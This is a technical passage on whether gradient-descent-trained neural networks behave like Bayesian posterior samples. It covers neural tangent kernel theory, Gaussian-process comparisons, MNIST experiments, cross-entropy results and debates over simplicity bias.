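$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Here f₀ is the function that the initial weights θ₀ compute. Under squared loss, gradient descent with small steps then has an explicit solution. Write **f**₀ for the initial outputs at the training inputs and **f**₀,∗ for those at the test inputs. After long training the test outputs are

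$$\mathbf{f}_* = \mathbf{f}_{0,*} + \Theta_*^{\top}\Theta^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{f}_0)$$

where Θ is the matrix of neural tangent kernel values between training inputs, and Θ∗ holds the values between training and test inputs.

This is the rule for updating a prior draw into a posterior draw, except that the tangent kernel Θ replaces K in the weights K∗ᵀK⁻¹. The two updates agree if Θ is a multiple of K, as in networks with identity activations and no biases.

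In the three-input example with two hidden layers, two different inputs have a correlation of 0.23 under the tangent kernel, compared with 0.5 under K. The tangent kernel is the sum of contributions from the three layers of weights. For a single input, each layer contributes 1, so the diagonal entries are 3. For two different inputs, the output weights contribute about 0.50 and the middle weights 0.19. The first layer contributes nothing because the inputs are orthogonal, so changing its weights to fit one input has no effect on the sums for another. The total is 0.69, and dividing it by 3 gives the correlation of 0.23.

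With both training labels equal to +1, each training output's shortfall now counts with weight 0.69/(3 + 0.69) = 0.19 rather than 1/3:

| Distribution of the test output | Mean | Variance | Probability of + |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process posterior | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Very wide network, all layers trained | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The trained network's variance is at least that of the noise-free posterior, because the weights K∗ᵀK⁻¹ minimize the variance.

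P_SGD and P_B are therefore not equal in general, even in the infinite-width limit. As a network gets wider, with all its layers trained by gradient descent with small steps on squared loss, its distribution approaches the one in the second row of the table, not the first. For one hidden layer of n units, *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) shows that the squared Wasserstein distance between the trained network's output at any single test input and its Gaussian limit is at most of order (log n)/n.

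The theorem assumes smooth, bounded units, which excludes ReLU, though Mosig García and colleagues expect the result to hold for ReLU too. The constant in the bound grows rapidly as the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel matrix shrinks, so nearly identical training images loosen the bound. The bound also contains a term that grows with the eighth power of training time. Extra width makes this term negligible if training time grows like any power of n, but not if training is unlimited. Mosig García and colleagues tested the theorem by training 10,000 networks on a single training point at each of several widths between 2 and 256, and the distance fell roughly as a power of the width. This test covers one output at a time, so it provides little evidence about the probability of a labelling of a hundred images.

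### The tangent kernel on real images

On MNIST, Mingard and colleagues found that the Bayesian posterior predicted trained networks better than the tangent kernel did, although one would expect the opposite. They drew 10 million samples from the tangent-kernel distribution under squared loss. The samples had an average error of 1.69%, compared with 1.61% for the posterior and 1.88% for SGD. But they missed labellings that accounted for 34% of the probability under SGD and 22% under the posterior, and they concentrated heavily on one labelling with two errors.

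Mingard and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the theory's infinitely small learning rate may be responsible. The networks may also have been too narrow. The linear approximation requires networks that are very wide relative to the amount of data, and these had 1,024 units per layer for 10,000 images. Average test error would have hidden the disagreement, which is a good reason to compare the probabilities of individual functions.

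### The tangent kernel under cross-entropy

Cross-entropy creates a further difficulty for this theory. With ordinary labels, the outputs never stop growing, so long training moves the weights far from their initial values and changes the tangent kernel. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, proved that training avoids this if it penalizes the squared distance between the weights and their initial values, or if it uses label smoothing, which replaces each label with probabilities that are positive for every class. With either change, the gap between a network with smooth units and its linear approximation shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

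One test of the theory trained a four-layer network to separate odd from even MNIST digits. The tangent kernel diverged with ordinary labels but stayed almost constant with a small penalty, even in fairly narrow networks. With label smoothing alone, the kernel stabilized only after moving noticeably from its initial value.

With the penalty, each trained network converges to the most probable function of a Gaussian-process classifier with the tangent kernel as its covariance, a softmax likelihood, and the network's initial function as its prior mean. Repeated training therefore produces a collection of posterior peaks, one for each initial function, rather than posterior samples. Plenk and colleagues approximated the spread of this collection and showed that it is always narrower than Laplace's approximation to the corresponding posterior. Their result counts against treating an ordinary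 ensemble of classifiers as exact Bayesian inference, even in the infinite-width limit.

It doesn't directly contradict the MNIST comparison, where the networks had ReLU units and were trained on ordinary labels with no penalty. Stopping at the first epoch without errors may have kept their outputs from growing very large, but neither theorem covers that case.

### Do the networks agree only because they are wide?

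A network close to the linear regime fits the data with a nearly fixed kernel, and the Gaussian process uses a different kernel. If both kernels treat nearby images as similar, we'd expect similar predictions, and the agreement would tell us little about networks that learn new features during training. Yang and Hu (2021), in *Tensor Programs IV*, showed that infinitely wide networks can't learn features with the standard scaling of the weights. They consider feature learning crucial for pretraining, in which a network learns one task and then adapts to another. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel can't learn features either.

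The experiments provide some evidence against this explanation. The trained MNIST networks matched the posterior better than the tangent kernel, so they probably weren't fully in the linear regime. The Boolean network had only 40 units per layer, and its agreement with random sampling didn't depend on any infinite-width limit. But neither task requires pretraining or elaborate features, so the experiments don't show whether the agreement would hold in a network that relies on them.

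*Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) disputes how much feature learning matters. It attributes the weak performance of infinite-width models at least partly to the simple optimisers they assume, and reports that a new limit based on Adam-like training closes the gap with finite networks. This result supports the kernel view of neural networks but weakens the claim that the optimiser is secondary, since the improvement comes from changing the optimiser.

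### Does "simple" just mean smooth?

The prior's preference for simple functions is supposed to explain why the posterior generalises. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an outside summary of the work, describes these functions as having low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short computer program can compute them. A reader objected that this description was misleading because the measures used in the experiments capture only some kinds of simplicity. Mingard replied that Kolmogorov complexity isn't the best measure here.

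The MNIST experiments support the reader's view. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, the share of images that have a differently labelled input close by, so low complexity here is a kind of smoothness. They also cite a proof that random ReLU networks are much less sensitive to changes in single inputs than random functions are. Checking whether the number of black pixels is odd takes one line of code, but changing any pixel changes the answer, so we should expect random networks to compute this function very rarely.

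Another comment under the summary gives the example of a network with two binary inputs and no hidden layer, whose two weights and bias are drawn uniformly from the same interval around zero. This network computes the constant function "always 1" with probability 13/48, OR with probability 2/48, and AND with probability 1/48. AND and OR are equally short as programs, so the difference in their probabilities comes from the architecture and from coding the inputs as 0 and 1. The network can't compute exclusive-or.

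The theoretical link to program length also works in only one direction. The bound that Mingard and colleagues use has the form

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

where K̃(f) is a computable estimate of complexity and a and b depend on the network. It implies that complex functions have low probability, but it allows simple functions to have low probability too. Mingard says that the bound describes the data quite accurately for several complexity measures.

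This objection affects how far we can generalise from digits to other problems, not the match between P_SGD and P_B. A preference for smooth functions helps when similar inputs usually share a label, as images of digits do, and may not help when the labels follow a short rule that often gives similar inputs different labels.

### Would it hold for larger tasks?

Measuring how often training finds a function requires the same function to turn up repeatedly. The experiments therefore used two classes, at most 100 test inputs, and tasks on which the networks make few errors. Mingard and colleagues also preprocessed the film reviews, for example by removing the most common words, so that some labellings would recur. These choices select problems with a sharply peaked posterior, where their volume argument predicts good agreement. They acknowledge that the optimiser may have a larger effect on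 tasks with higher error.

They suggest estimating results for larger test sets by multiplying probabilities from smaller ones. This helps with larger sets of digits but not with harder tasks, and training a modern language model thousands of times isn't feasible. Scherlis and Belrose's method needs only one trained network, so it can be used on language models. It estimates how likely random weights are to produce that network's behaviour. The comparison also requires knowing how often training would produce the same behaviour, which nobody can measure without repeating the training.
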